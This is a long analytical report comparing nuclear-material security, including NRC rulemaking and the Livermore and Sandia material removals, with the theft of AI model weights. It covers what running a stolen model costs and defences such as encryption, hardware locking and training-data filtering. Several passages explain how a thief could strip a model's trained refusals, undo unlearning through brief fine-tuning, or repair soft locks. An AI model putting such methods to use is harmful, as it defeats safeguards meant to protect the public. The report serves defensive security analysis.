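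In April 2016 the commissioners suspended the work so that the NRC could consult other agencies. When they restarted it in August 2018, they dropped attractiveness and limited the work to writing the NRC's post-September 11 security orders into regulation. The staff published this narrower proposal in March 2019 and soon concluded that it was not worth finishing. The sites were already following the orders, and some requirements were too sensitive to publish, so companies would have had to consult both the orders and the new rule. A draft notice, NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits by $770,000.

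The NRC never adopted that notice. In August 2021 the commissioners rejected the staff's recommendation to stop the rulemaking and asked for "a full range of options", according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2021). The vote was 2 to 1. JD Supra's *Commission Denies NRC Staff Request to Discontinue ISFSI Security Rulemaking* explains that the majority objected to how an earlier commission had used the budget process to narrow the rule. The cost estimate was also a poor reason to drop attractiveness, because it covered only the narrowed rule.

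The options Reed described in 2022 included resuming the 2015 rule and raising the radiation threshold for self-protecting fuel. In March 2025, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2025) still listed the rulemaking as a high priority, with no date for any further step.

### Three cancellations and a new proposal

In February 2026 the NRC (2026) ended three other rulemakings. It attributed all three decisions to changed priorities under President Trump's Executive Order 14300, which calls for reform of the agency. It gave further reasons for two of them.

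| Planned rule | What it would have done | Further reason for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository security and material accounting, proposed in 2007 | Set requirements for training, access, defence and accounting at Yucca Mountain in Nevada | Too much time had passed |
| Repository fitness for duty, begun in 2008 | Limited guards' fatigue and restored drug and alcohol rules | None |
| Enhanced weapons for spent fuel storage and transport, begun in 2015 | Let more kinds of site obtain more powerful weapons for their guards | No additional companies had expressed interest |

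The immediate effect is small because the United States has no repository for the first two rules to cover, and the NRC can still authorise the weapons case by case. None of the three rules would have graded spent fuel by attractiveness. But the fuel's radiation barrier will keep fading, so the NRC will need to reconsider how to guard the fuel.

The NRC then proposed a much broader revision in June 2026. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) aims to reduce the burden on companies "where appropriate" while keeping adequate security, and was open for comment until July 27. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* criticises the proposal overall, but welcomes a provision that would make owners of HALEU guard it more closely against theft. This provision would partly achieve what Kemp and colleagues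 wanted. In the same statement, Lyman argues that local police cannot replace trained private guards, because they have other duties and may respond late. His objection also applies to any lower category that relies on the police to recover stolen material.

### What Livermore and Sandia saved

The best-documented savings come from Livermore, which shipped its Category I and II material to other sites by September 2012. It did not make the material less attractive first, so the figures measure what a site saves when it drops to Category III, whatever the method.

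| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Preparing and shipping the material, 2008–2012 | $41.3 million |
| Bonuses to keep guards until the end | $15.2 million |
| Saving per year, as NNSA forecast in 2008 | About $30 million |
| Saving per year, as NNSA announced in 2012 | About $40 million |

The first figure is an estimate from GAO's report and excludes inflation and any reserve for problems. The bonuses and the 2008 forecast come from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012), and the last figure comes from NNSA. The two costs total $56.5 million, which the savings would repay in a year and a half to two years. These are projections, not a comparison of actual security budgets before and after. They also leave out whatever the receiving sites spent on the extra material, although sites that already had Category I guards may not have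 needed many more.

Livermore's security weakened while its nuclear material was being removed. In April 2008 DOE inspectors gave its guard force the lowest possible rating. Experienced staff had left after NNSA announced the removal. DOE had also let Livermore prepare for a weaker attack than most other sites and spend money meant for security upgrades on removing the material. This was defensible because faster removal ends the risk sooner, but it left the laboratory less prepared for several years while it still held weapons-usable material. The bonuses of up to $50,000 per guard over three years were a sensible response to the loss of experienced staff.

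Sandia finished in February 2008, seven months early, and was the first NNSA site to drop below Category II, according to NNSA's *First Phase of Nuclear Material Consolidation Complete* (2008). It closed guard posts and disposed of surplus weapons. The announcement gave no figure for the savings.

Cutting guards is much riskier when the material stays on site. NNSA has at times reviewed its sites for security spending it could cut, and identified up to $53 million. Officials and contractors at several sites told GAO that some of the recommended cuts affected critical guard posts and patrols.

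### Checks before a site reduces its guard

A reviewer should first add up everything that one group of thieves could reach in a single attack. NNSA removed Livermore's Category II material along with the rest because thieves could have combined it into a Category I quantity. The NRC schedules Category II shipments of HEU so that the total on the road at any time stays below the Category I threshold. Because DOE's level D has no Category I, a warehouse of mixed-oxide fuel would stay in Category II however many assemblies it held. The NRC's staff thought the fuel might need a limit on combined quantities.

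The rating may also rise with time. Durán and colleagues developed software to estimate when the fuel at each American power station will stop being self-protecting. For a given burnup, the dose rate is roughly proportional to the uranium an assembly started with, which ranges from 220 to 490 kilograms in pressurised-water reactors. Two assemblies of the same age and burnup could therefore fall below the threshold about 35 years apart. The site may also change if the reactor closes and the fuel stays behind, creating an "orphan" site. For these reasons, any permission for lighter guarding should have an expiry date.

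Reducing the risk in a vault can increase it elsewhere. Livermore had to stabilise its material and ship more than 250 packages, and each package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare. Some of the risk could also return to Livermore. After the removal, Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group, objected to a draft DOE plan to truck plutonium bomb cores there from Los Alamos several times a year for tests. Livermore would by then have about 126 fewer guards. Putting material in a lower category can also make transport less secure, because it would let commercial carriers move mixed-oxide fuel that now needs DOE's fleet.

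Sabotage needs a separate assessment, because a saboteur does not have to process the material. The NRC staff's 2009 plan would have left the existing protection against sabotage in place whatever the material's new category. A site should work out what protection it needs against theft and against sabotage, and keep whichever is stronger.

Finally, the reviewer should check what kind of thief the rating is based on. In the earlier example, a small group had a 3 percent chance of completing five added processing steps. With the lighter guard described above, its overall chance of making a bomb is 10 percent × 40 percent × 3 percent, or about 0.1 percent, well below the original 0.8 percent. The more skilled group in that example had a 33 percent chance of completing the steps, which makes its overall chance 1.3 percent. The site would be less safe than it was with the original material and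 the full guard.

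## Estimating what stolen AI model weights are worth to a thief

A chatbot turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training and uses at every step. A leading model can have trillions of them, stored in one or more files that a computer can copy like any other. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, estimates that he spends almost half his time "protecting that one file".

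Nobody appears to have rated weights by their attractiveness to a thief, as DOE and the national laboratories have rated uranium and plutonium. *Weights Proliferation* (2026), an essay on regulating computing power, comes closest. It contrasts enriched uranium, which inspectors can account for, with weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but it does not assess how useful either would be to a thief. Any such comparison therefore extrapolates from the nuclear work, and no agency has endorsed one.

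### Making a model and running it

Training starts with more or less random weights. The model predicts text from an enormous collection, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. These figures leave out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure. Training GPT-4 on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI calculation, would have taken thousands of years.

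Running a finished model costs far less than training it, because the user pays only for the text he wants. Engineers count text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and three words make about four tokens. As a rule of thumb, a token takes three times as much arithmetic in training as in use, because in training the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to process about 45 trillion in use to match the arithmetic of its training. In 2024, RAND put the cost of use at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the $78 million spent on GPT-4 would pay for about 12 trillion words.

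Even uranium enriched to 20 percent needs further enrichment to reach weapons grade, whereas finished weights have had all their training done.

The thief could pay the owner for access to most such models, often quite cheaply, so he must want more than the answers. One attraction is freedom from the owner's controls. The owner can monitor customers and close their accounts. Sella Nevo of RAND points out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that someone who runs the model himself avoids both controls and can also remove the refusals the owner trained into it.

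### What a thief has to add

RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation). The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

In practice, the thief also needs a few other things, including the tokenizer, a small file that converts text to numbers and back, and serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests. Good serving software is free. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how one such program could run Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the day its weights came out. The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes a ready-made configuration in its *Kimi K3*.

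Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model: its developer, Moonshot, lets anyone download the weights and wanted outsiders to run it. A model stolen from a closed company would come without help from its developer, so the thieves would need an engineer who could adapt the software to an unpublished design. This is a real obstacle for amateurs, but many engineers outside the leading companies now do similar work on open models, so the skill is probably much less scarce than the ability to process plutonium.

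A thief who wants the model to carry out tasks, not just answer questions, also needs a *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and other programs. He can use an existing one. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes keeping Anthropic's coding harness and changing only the model.

### A terabyte of memory

The chips are the one expensive item. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, and the chips need to hold all of it in fast memory. This is true even of models that use only a small share of their weights for each token, because they use different weights from one token to the next.

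An NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A standard machine with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, so the weights would fit and leave 128 gigabytes free. But every conversation also uses memory, and long ones use a lot. For Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model of the same size, vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* lists 16 H200s, or two machines, as a tested configuration.

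Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $4.61 an hour for an H200 in November 2026. At that price, renting 16 costs about $74 an hour, $1,770 a day or $646,000 a year. Prices range from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour per chip, so 16 could cost from $33 to $220 an hour. The reported cost of training GPT-4 would cover 120 years of renting 16 H200s at the median price.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits lowers the rent. At four bits, or half a byte, a later version of Kimi K2 takes up 594 gigabytes and fits in one eight-chip machine, which halves the rent. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, but its file is about 1.56 terabytes because it also uses fewer bits per parameter. The chipmaker AMD ran it on eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. On November 12, 2026, the rental company Spheron offered eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips for $53.92 an hour to customers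 who would accept interruptions. At Sarı's median price for uninterrupted use, they would cost about $75 an hour, almost the same as the 16 older chips.

These prices would stop hardly anyone able to steal the file. An insider could pay for a weekend's use out of his savings. The terabyte of memory is a little like a critical mass, because a thief with much less cannot run the model at normal speed. But it is a softer limit, because a patient user can run a model slowly from cheaper memory, and a thief can rent the hardware he lacks, which he could not do with an enrichment plant. The risk of exposure may deter a thief from renting more than the price does, since he has to put the file on another company's machines and pay for them.

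### One copy or thousands

A single running copy of a model can produce more than enough text for a criminal group that wants help with hacking. On 16 of NVIDIA's newer chips, vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 118 tokens a second for each user, and at up to 370 with a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Even the slower speed gives one user more than 7 million words a day.

A state that wanted the model to work throughout its economy, or to run a large research programme, would need far more. The following figures simply multiply the 16-chip example at the median price:

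| Copies running | H200 chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $74 | $650,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | $7,400 | $65 million |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $74,000 | $650 million |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | $740,000 | $6.5 billion |

The table is only a rough guide, because a large customer would negotiate a lower price and one copy can serve many users at once. Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. According to Sarı, only 15 percent of the rental listings for NVIDIA's B200 and 10 percent of those for the B300 were definitely available on November 5, although some of the others gave no stock status.

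Large operators also get more output from each chip. Fetching weights from memory takes time, and a large operator can use one fetch for many requests at once. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading the trillion-parameter model over 128 H200s for this reason. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3 to customers, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). A thief with one small installation therefore pays more per word than the owner does.

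It is hard to profit from a stolen model by selling access to it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He allows an exception if the stolen model is better value than anything on the market, but expects that the owner would then release the model and undercut the thief.

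Unlike the extra processing steps that protect nuclear material, the need for chips hinders a small group less than a state. Chips are a minor expense for a group that wants to run one copy of the model, but the need for them can severely limit a state that wants to run thousands.

### How a copy differs from stolen metal

When someone steals uranium, the owner has less of it, so an inventory can in principle reveal the loss. Copying weights leaves the original in place. SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that skilled intruders could take weights without altering the file, so that the owner might never know. The owner has to detect the copying itself, because checking the file afterwards won't reveal it.

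The thief also keeps a copy of the weights after selling them or giving them away, and so can sell the same file to ten buyers, any of whom can resell it. A seller of HEU has less left after each deal. Repeat sales probably lower the price of weights, since a buyer cannot count on being the only one. Banerjee thinks a foreign government might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but doubts the file would be worth much if free models are only a couple of months behind.

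Stolen weights are nearly impossible to recover because police who seize a drive cannot tell whether it held the only copy, whereas seizing stolen uranium reduces the amount at large. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Quantity also affects the value of weights and nuclear material differently. Half of a stolen stock of uranium may still be enough for a bomb, while half of a weights file is nearly useless. But every full copy of the weights is worth as much as the original, so deleting nine copies out of ten gives thieves fewer places to attack without reducing what they gain from stealing one. RAND still recommends limiting copies, by keeping them all on a few closely monitored systems.

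### How long a stolen model keeps its value

Highly enriched uranium stolen today will still be usable in a century. A weights file does not decay either, but it loses value as other models overtake it. Open-weight models matter most here, because a thief can download them instead of stealing.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a broad index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

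If that gap held, a thief who copied the best public model on its release day would have about three months before an equally good model was free. If he needed a month to get it running, he would have about two months to use it.

How far open models lag depends on what the thief wants to do. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged 4 months since January 2026 on its own general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, found a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were private.

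Nevo accepts that obsolescence matters in a race between countries, though he thinks a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worries more about a stolen model that could help someone do something terrible, which would be just as dangerous after its owner built a better one a few months later. He is right if the newer model is closed, because outsiders can use it only under the owner's controls. But once an open model has the same dangerous ability, the theft adds little danger, because anyone could do the same harm without the stolen file.

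### File size as a form of bulk

Large file sizes can make model weights harder to steal, much as mass and bulk do for nuclear material. RAND expects files of several terabytes to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second would transfer it in a little over two hours. At a million bits a second, the transfer would take 93 days, the same as Raschka's lag, so a free model might be just as good by the time the copy was complete. A busy service would probably need a faster connection. Still, the example shows that delay can reduce the value of the theft as well as its chance of success, though it has no comparable effect on the value of plutonium.

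The size of the weights file offers little protection against an insider who can connect a drive, because a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, whereas a heavy fuel assembly is a burden to anyone. Research on compression weakens this barrier further because a smaller file is easier to take unnoticed, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns.

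### Unreleased models and research secrets

Raschka compared only publicly available models, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who takes a model four months before its release gains those four months on top of the roughly three before an open model catches up. He also gets a model he could not have rented. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of such internal models is the real risk to American interests.

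Banerjee reasons that an unreleased model is most valuable if it speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes its owner's research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it might gain a similar boost and catch up much more easily. However, this use requires running many copies of the model, so the country's supply of chips would limit the gain.

Research methods are a separate target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that stolen weights give a thief one model he can run at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model he trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing such a method would be like stealing the design of a better enrichment plant rather than a quantity of enriched uranium.

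Weights reveal a model's architecture and some of the methods used to build it, but probably not most of them. Banerjee suspects that thieves who could reach the weights would usually have taken many of the company's research secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say those secrets have no "size defense". Some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

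A stolen training method is worth less than stolen weights to a thief who cannot use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but this excluded its earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A small group without such resources could do little with a stolen method except sell it to someone who had them.

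## Making stolen AI model weights less useful

A thief who copies an ordinary weights file needs only chips and software to run the model. The owner can make the copy less useful by holding back something the file needs, altering the weights so that they work properly only on approved chips, or training the model without the knowledge that would do most harm in a thief's hands. The first two methods can spoil the whole model for a thief, but the third spoils it only for certain purposes. A rival company that wanted the model for programming, for example, would lose almost nothing if that knowledge were missing.

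### Withholding a key or part of the model

The smallest thing an owner can hold back is an encryption key. Software scrambles the weights with the key before storing them and unscrambles them when a machine runs the model. Keys are commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, which allows about 10^77 different keys, far too many for anyone to try.

Chips cannot normally calculate with scrambled numbers, so the weights must be unscrambled inside the machine, where an intruder might read them. To prevent this, the owner can keep the key and the unscrambled weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's other software cannot read. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) lists this feature for NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips but not for the older A100.

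The protection is expensive and slows the model down. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the overhead of encrypting a model as high and adds that an encrypted model is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as a chip's timing or power use. In DeepLock, a 2020 scheme by Alam and colleagues, unscrambling the weights more than doubled the time that small image classifiers took to answer. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid exposing the weights, but Li and colleagues consider it far too slow for practical use.

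The owner can also split the model so that no single place holds all of it. In the strictest version, software generates a file of random numbers as large as the weights, combines the two, and stores the result in one place and the random numbers in another. A thief who gets only one of the files can't use it, no matter how much computing power they have. A less demanding version runs a small, sensitive part of the model inside a trusted execution environment and the rest on ordinary hardware.

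If the owner withholds only part of the model, the choice of part matters more than its size. Li and colleagues cite a finding that one 13-billion-parameter model performed only slightly worse after researchers removed a quarter of its layers. A thief who stole the other three quarters would therefore have a fairly good model. They also cite evidence that suppressing six unusually large values in a smaller model did more damage than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. The owner should withhold a part that the model depends on this heavily, but if the part is small, a capable thief may be able to train a substitute.

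It is debatable whether encryption counts as an intrinsic barrier, the only kind the National Academies panel accepted for plutonium. Unlike a vault, encryption stays with the file after it is stolen. But someone who steals both the file and the key can run the model immediately, whereas someone who steals diluted uranium still has a lot of work to do. Encryption mainly reduces what has to be guarded from a terabyte of weights to a 32-byte key, so it is closer to a vault than to dilution.

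An encryption key is small enough to store in a tamper-resistant chip, which could not hold the whole model. But a key is also short enough to write on a piece of paper, so file size no longer slows the thief down. Every machine that runs the model also needs access to the key, and a large service may use thousands of machines.

How much encryption helps the owner depends on whether a thief has to steal the file and the key separately. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting the file and, independently, a 10 percent chance of getting the key. The chance of getting both is 1 percent. If the same administrator's password opens both systems, the chance is still 10 percent. Encryption therefore protects well against someone who steals a backup drive or intercepts a transfer, but poorly against an insider who manages the machines that run the model. A state's intelligence service with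 months of access to the company's network might also get both the file and the key.

Unlike any treatment of uranium, encryption can make a file permanently useless after it is stolen, even if nobody noticed the theft. This works only if the owner changes keys regularly and destroys every copy of the old key before the thief gets one.

### Soft locking

Hardware locking is meant to build a restriction into the weights themselves, so that the model works properly only on approved hardware. Clifford and colleagues assume the thief has the weights and the model's architecture but not the approved hardware. They distinguish *soft* locking, which makes the model slow or inaccurate on other chips, from *hard* locking, which makes it useless on them.

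Soft locking exploits differences in the shortcuts that chips support. One shortcut is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, because certain chips can skip the zeros and run faster. Another is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits, in formats that not every chip can handle. The owner gives the finished model some extra training so that it works under the approved settings and fails under others. For pruning, the training minimises this quantity:

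L = ℓ(f(x, p1), y) + λ [ε − ℓ(f(x, p2), y)]²

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and f(x, p) is the model's output after pruning a share p of its weights. The function ℓ measures error. The approved level of pruning is p1, and p2 is the level at which the owner wants the model to perform badly. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the model unless its error at p2 is close to a chosen high value, ε, and λ sets how much this penalty counts.

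Clifford and colleagues set ε to 5 and λ to 1. With the usual measure of error, a value of 5 means that the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among ten options. A model that starts with an error of 0.2 at the approved setting and 0.3 at the other has a total of 0.2 + (5 − 0.3)², or about 22.3. If training raises the second error to 4.8 without changing the first, the total falls to 0.24. Training therefore pushes the model towards being right at the approved setting and confidently wrong at the other.

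They tried this on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model. None of these has many more than 100 million parameters, so the largest is roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of a leading model. Some of the results for image classifiers were:

| Model and lock | Accuracy before locking | Locked, approved setting | Locked, other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, fails if 25 percent pruned | 93% | 93% | 10% |
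| ViT-B, fails if 25 percent pruned | 91% | 93% | 1% |
| ResNet18, 16-bit numbers approved, 8-bit integers not | 88% | 90% | 28% |
| ResNet50, 8-bit integers approved, another 8-bit format not | 89% | 50% | 43% |

The pruning locks worked very well and barely reduced the model's accuracy for its owner. The last lock failed because the two number formats were too similar for training to separate, and it ruined the model for its owner as well.

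A thief can also imitate the approved settings in software. In a speed test on a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this roughly halved the number of tokens the chip processed per second. If the same held for the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, the rent would rise from $74 to about $140 an hour, which probably wouldn't stop a thief. He might not have to pay the extra rent, since a lock tied to a type of chip does nothing against someone who can rent that type. Other customers can rent most of the chips that the leading companies use.

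The more general objection is that further training can repair a damaged model. When Clifford and colleagues retrained some of their locked image classifiers, those designed to fail at 50 percent pruning recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, but those designed to fail at 5 or 25 percent did not fully recover. A less demanding repair method, which needed no training data, worked on some locks but hardly at all on others.

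Earlier work on small image models had a similar result. In 2021, Xue and colleagues changed 23 to 48 parameters in each of three classifiers, and accuracy fell by more than 80 percent. Further training brought accuracy back to 56 to 64 percent. The recovery is not very surprising, because a locked model still contains nearly everything it learned, and further training has to correct only a small change.

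A thief also has to do only about as much work to remove a soft lock as the owner did to add it, whereas undoing downblending takes an enrichment plant. Locking one of the small models took about an hour on one chip, and Clifford and colleagues expect that removing a soft lock can take about as much work as ordinary fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a model to a task. Soft locking is useful mainly against casual users who lack the training data or the patience to repair the model.

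### Hard locking

Hard locking is closer to encryption, except that the key comes from the chip. Software measures a peculiarity of the approved chip, turns the measurement into a *fingerprint*, and uses the fingerprint to scramble the weights. When the chip loads the model, it measures itself again and uses the result to unscramble the weights. In a test on a ResNet18 classifier, accuracy was 95.4 percent with the right fingerprint and 10 percent with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. Locking added at most 2.7 seconds to the loading time, and the model then ran at normal speed.

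The strength of the lock depends on the fingerprint. One proposed fingerprint counts the clock cycles a chip needs to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so an attacker with enough time could try them all. Chips of the same family also often share the same value. A better fingerprint uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a chip's memory when the chip is switched on. Tiny manufacturing variations determine this pattern, which can supply more than 256 bits and identify a single chip.

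Clifford and colleagues also designed a version in which a wrong fingerprint produces numbers that look like real weights. An attacker then has to run the model to check each guess, which takes more computation as models get larger.

Locking a model to one chip is awkward for a company that runs it on thousands, since each chip needs its own version of the file. Chips also age and fail, and a new driver may change a chip's fingerprint. The company would presumably keep an unlocked master copy for such cases, and a thief would try to steal that instead. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around any of their locks. They intend the locks to supplement encryption and secure chips.

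### A lock built into the chip

Li and colleagues designed their lock, LLA, for large language models, which an earlier scheme called HPNN had barely affected. These models tolerate a lot of random damage, so the designers looked for where a small change does the most harm. A few values inside such a model are far larger than the rest and matter far more to its output. LLA finds the neurons that contribute most to these values in one layer and shuffles their outputs.

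In simplified form, let h be the list of intermediate values in that layer and W the weights that the model multiplies them by next. The secret key defines a matrix K that puts the values in a different order, and its transpose, Kᵀ, puts them back. The owner replaces W in the file with KᵀW. An approved chip contains a small extra circuit that reorders the values, so it calculates:

(hK)(KᵀW) = hW

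K and Kᵀ cancel, so the result is correct. A chip without the key calculates h(KᵀW), which pairs most of the shuffled values with the wrong weights. The owner can publish the whole file because the key never leaves the chip.

A thief might restore most of the model's ability by putting only the few most important values back in order. To prevent this, the designers also mix the protected values together before the shuffle, so that each has about the same influence and a thief has to get most of the order right.

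Tests of LLA covered four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Wrong keys made the models unusable at every setting tested. A key of 7,168 bits protected 2,048 neurons and increased computation by less than 0.1 percent. The best attacks returned at most 86 percent of the neurons to their original places when LLA protected 256 neurons, and at most 38 percent when it protected 8,192.

Each of those attacks had two hours on a single workstation. Someone who had stolen a model worth tens of millions of dollars would surely spend more. At the median price in the previous section, 16 H200 chips for a week would cost about $12,400 and provide more than a thousand times as many chip-hours. The tests therefore show that LLA resists a modest attempt, but not how it would fare against a well-funded one.

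Li and colleagues expect the lock to be stronger on larger models, which tend to have more of the unusually large values. That is plausible but untested, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest model they used. They also concede that someone with enough computing power might train a replacement for the entire locked part. The owner needs chips with the extra circuit, which a chipmaker would have to agree to add.

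If a manufacturer built such chips, LLA would work best against a small group that stole the file but could not get an approved chip. It would work less well against a state with its own data centres and engineers. It would not stop someone who took over a machine containing an approved chip, though they would have to use the model on that machine.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Companies usually deal with dangerous knowledge after training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by trying to make it forget the subject, which researchers call *unlearning*. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone who has the weights can undo these methods with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights once. This is possible because the knowledge is still in the model, much as plutonium is still present after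 chemical dilution.

They instead removed the knowledge from the training data. Their target was a set of biology topics that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An AI model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 papers on these topics, and a filter then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a second program reread the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones.

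The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the filtered topics, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes guess from the wording. In the original version of that test, the longest answer was correct 46 percent of the time, so the researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

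The filtering required less than 1 percent of the computing power that the owner used for training. It also held up much better than unlearning. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics, over as many as 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training.

The attack was also cheap, however. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $157 at the median price.

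O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do this much could do more. They think getting good data may be the real obstacle. The collection of papers and test questions they used cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A thief can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it did well on questions about the forbidden topics. Adding a second defence after training largely prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both further training and such passages. A thief who can find the right passages could also read them himself, so this weakness matters most if the model can combine many passages that he would not understand.

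### Successors in 2026

Filtering out whole documents wastes useful text, because a document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as the forbidden subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

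The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model picked up in training. It is not a measure of how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested that directly. They also removed medical documents, but every 50 training steps they used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

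| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. But retraining it still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.6 million words, or sixteen fairly long books. The retraining needed also grew more slowly with model size than the original training did. The largest model needed about five times as much retraining as the smallest, but its original training was nine times as long.

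It is easier to retrain a model to predict medical papers than to answer medical questions. After a longer attack, the two largest suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, so a thief may need more retraining than the table shows.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from the owner's honest customers. A vaccine researcher needs much of the same virology as someone planning an attack. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by directing each sensitive subject into its own small module during training. The owner can then remove a module for most customers and keep it for trusted ones. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

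They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and better than filtering when half of the data had no labels. With half the labels missing, a model without the relevant module was as good at the removed subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for a filtered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that also confines a subject to removable parameters. It works well even when some data is mislabelled, but uses somewhat more computing power.

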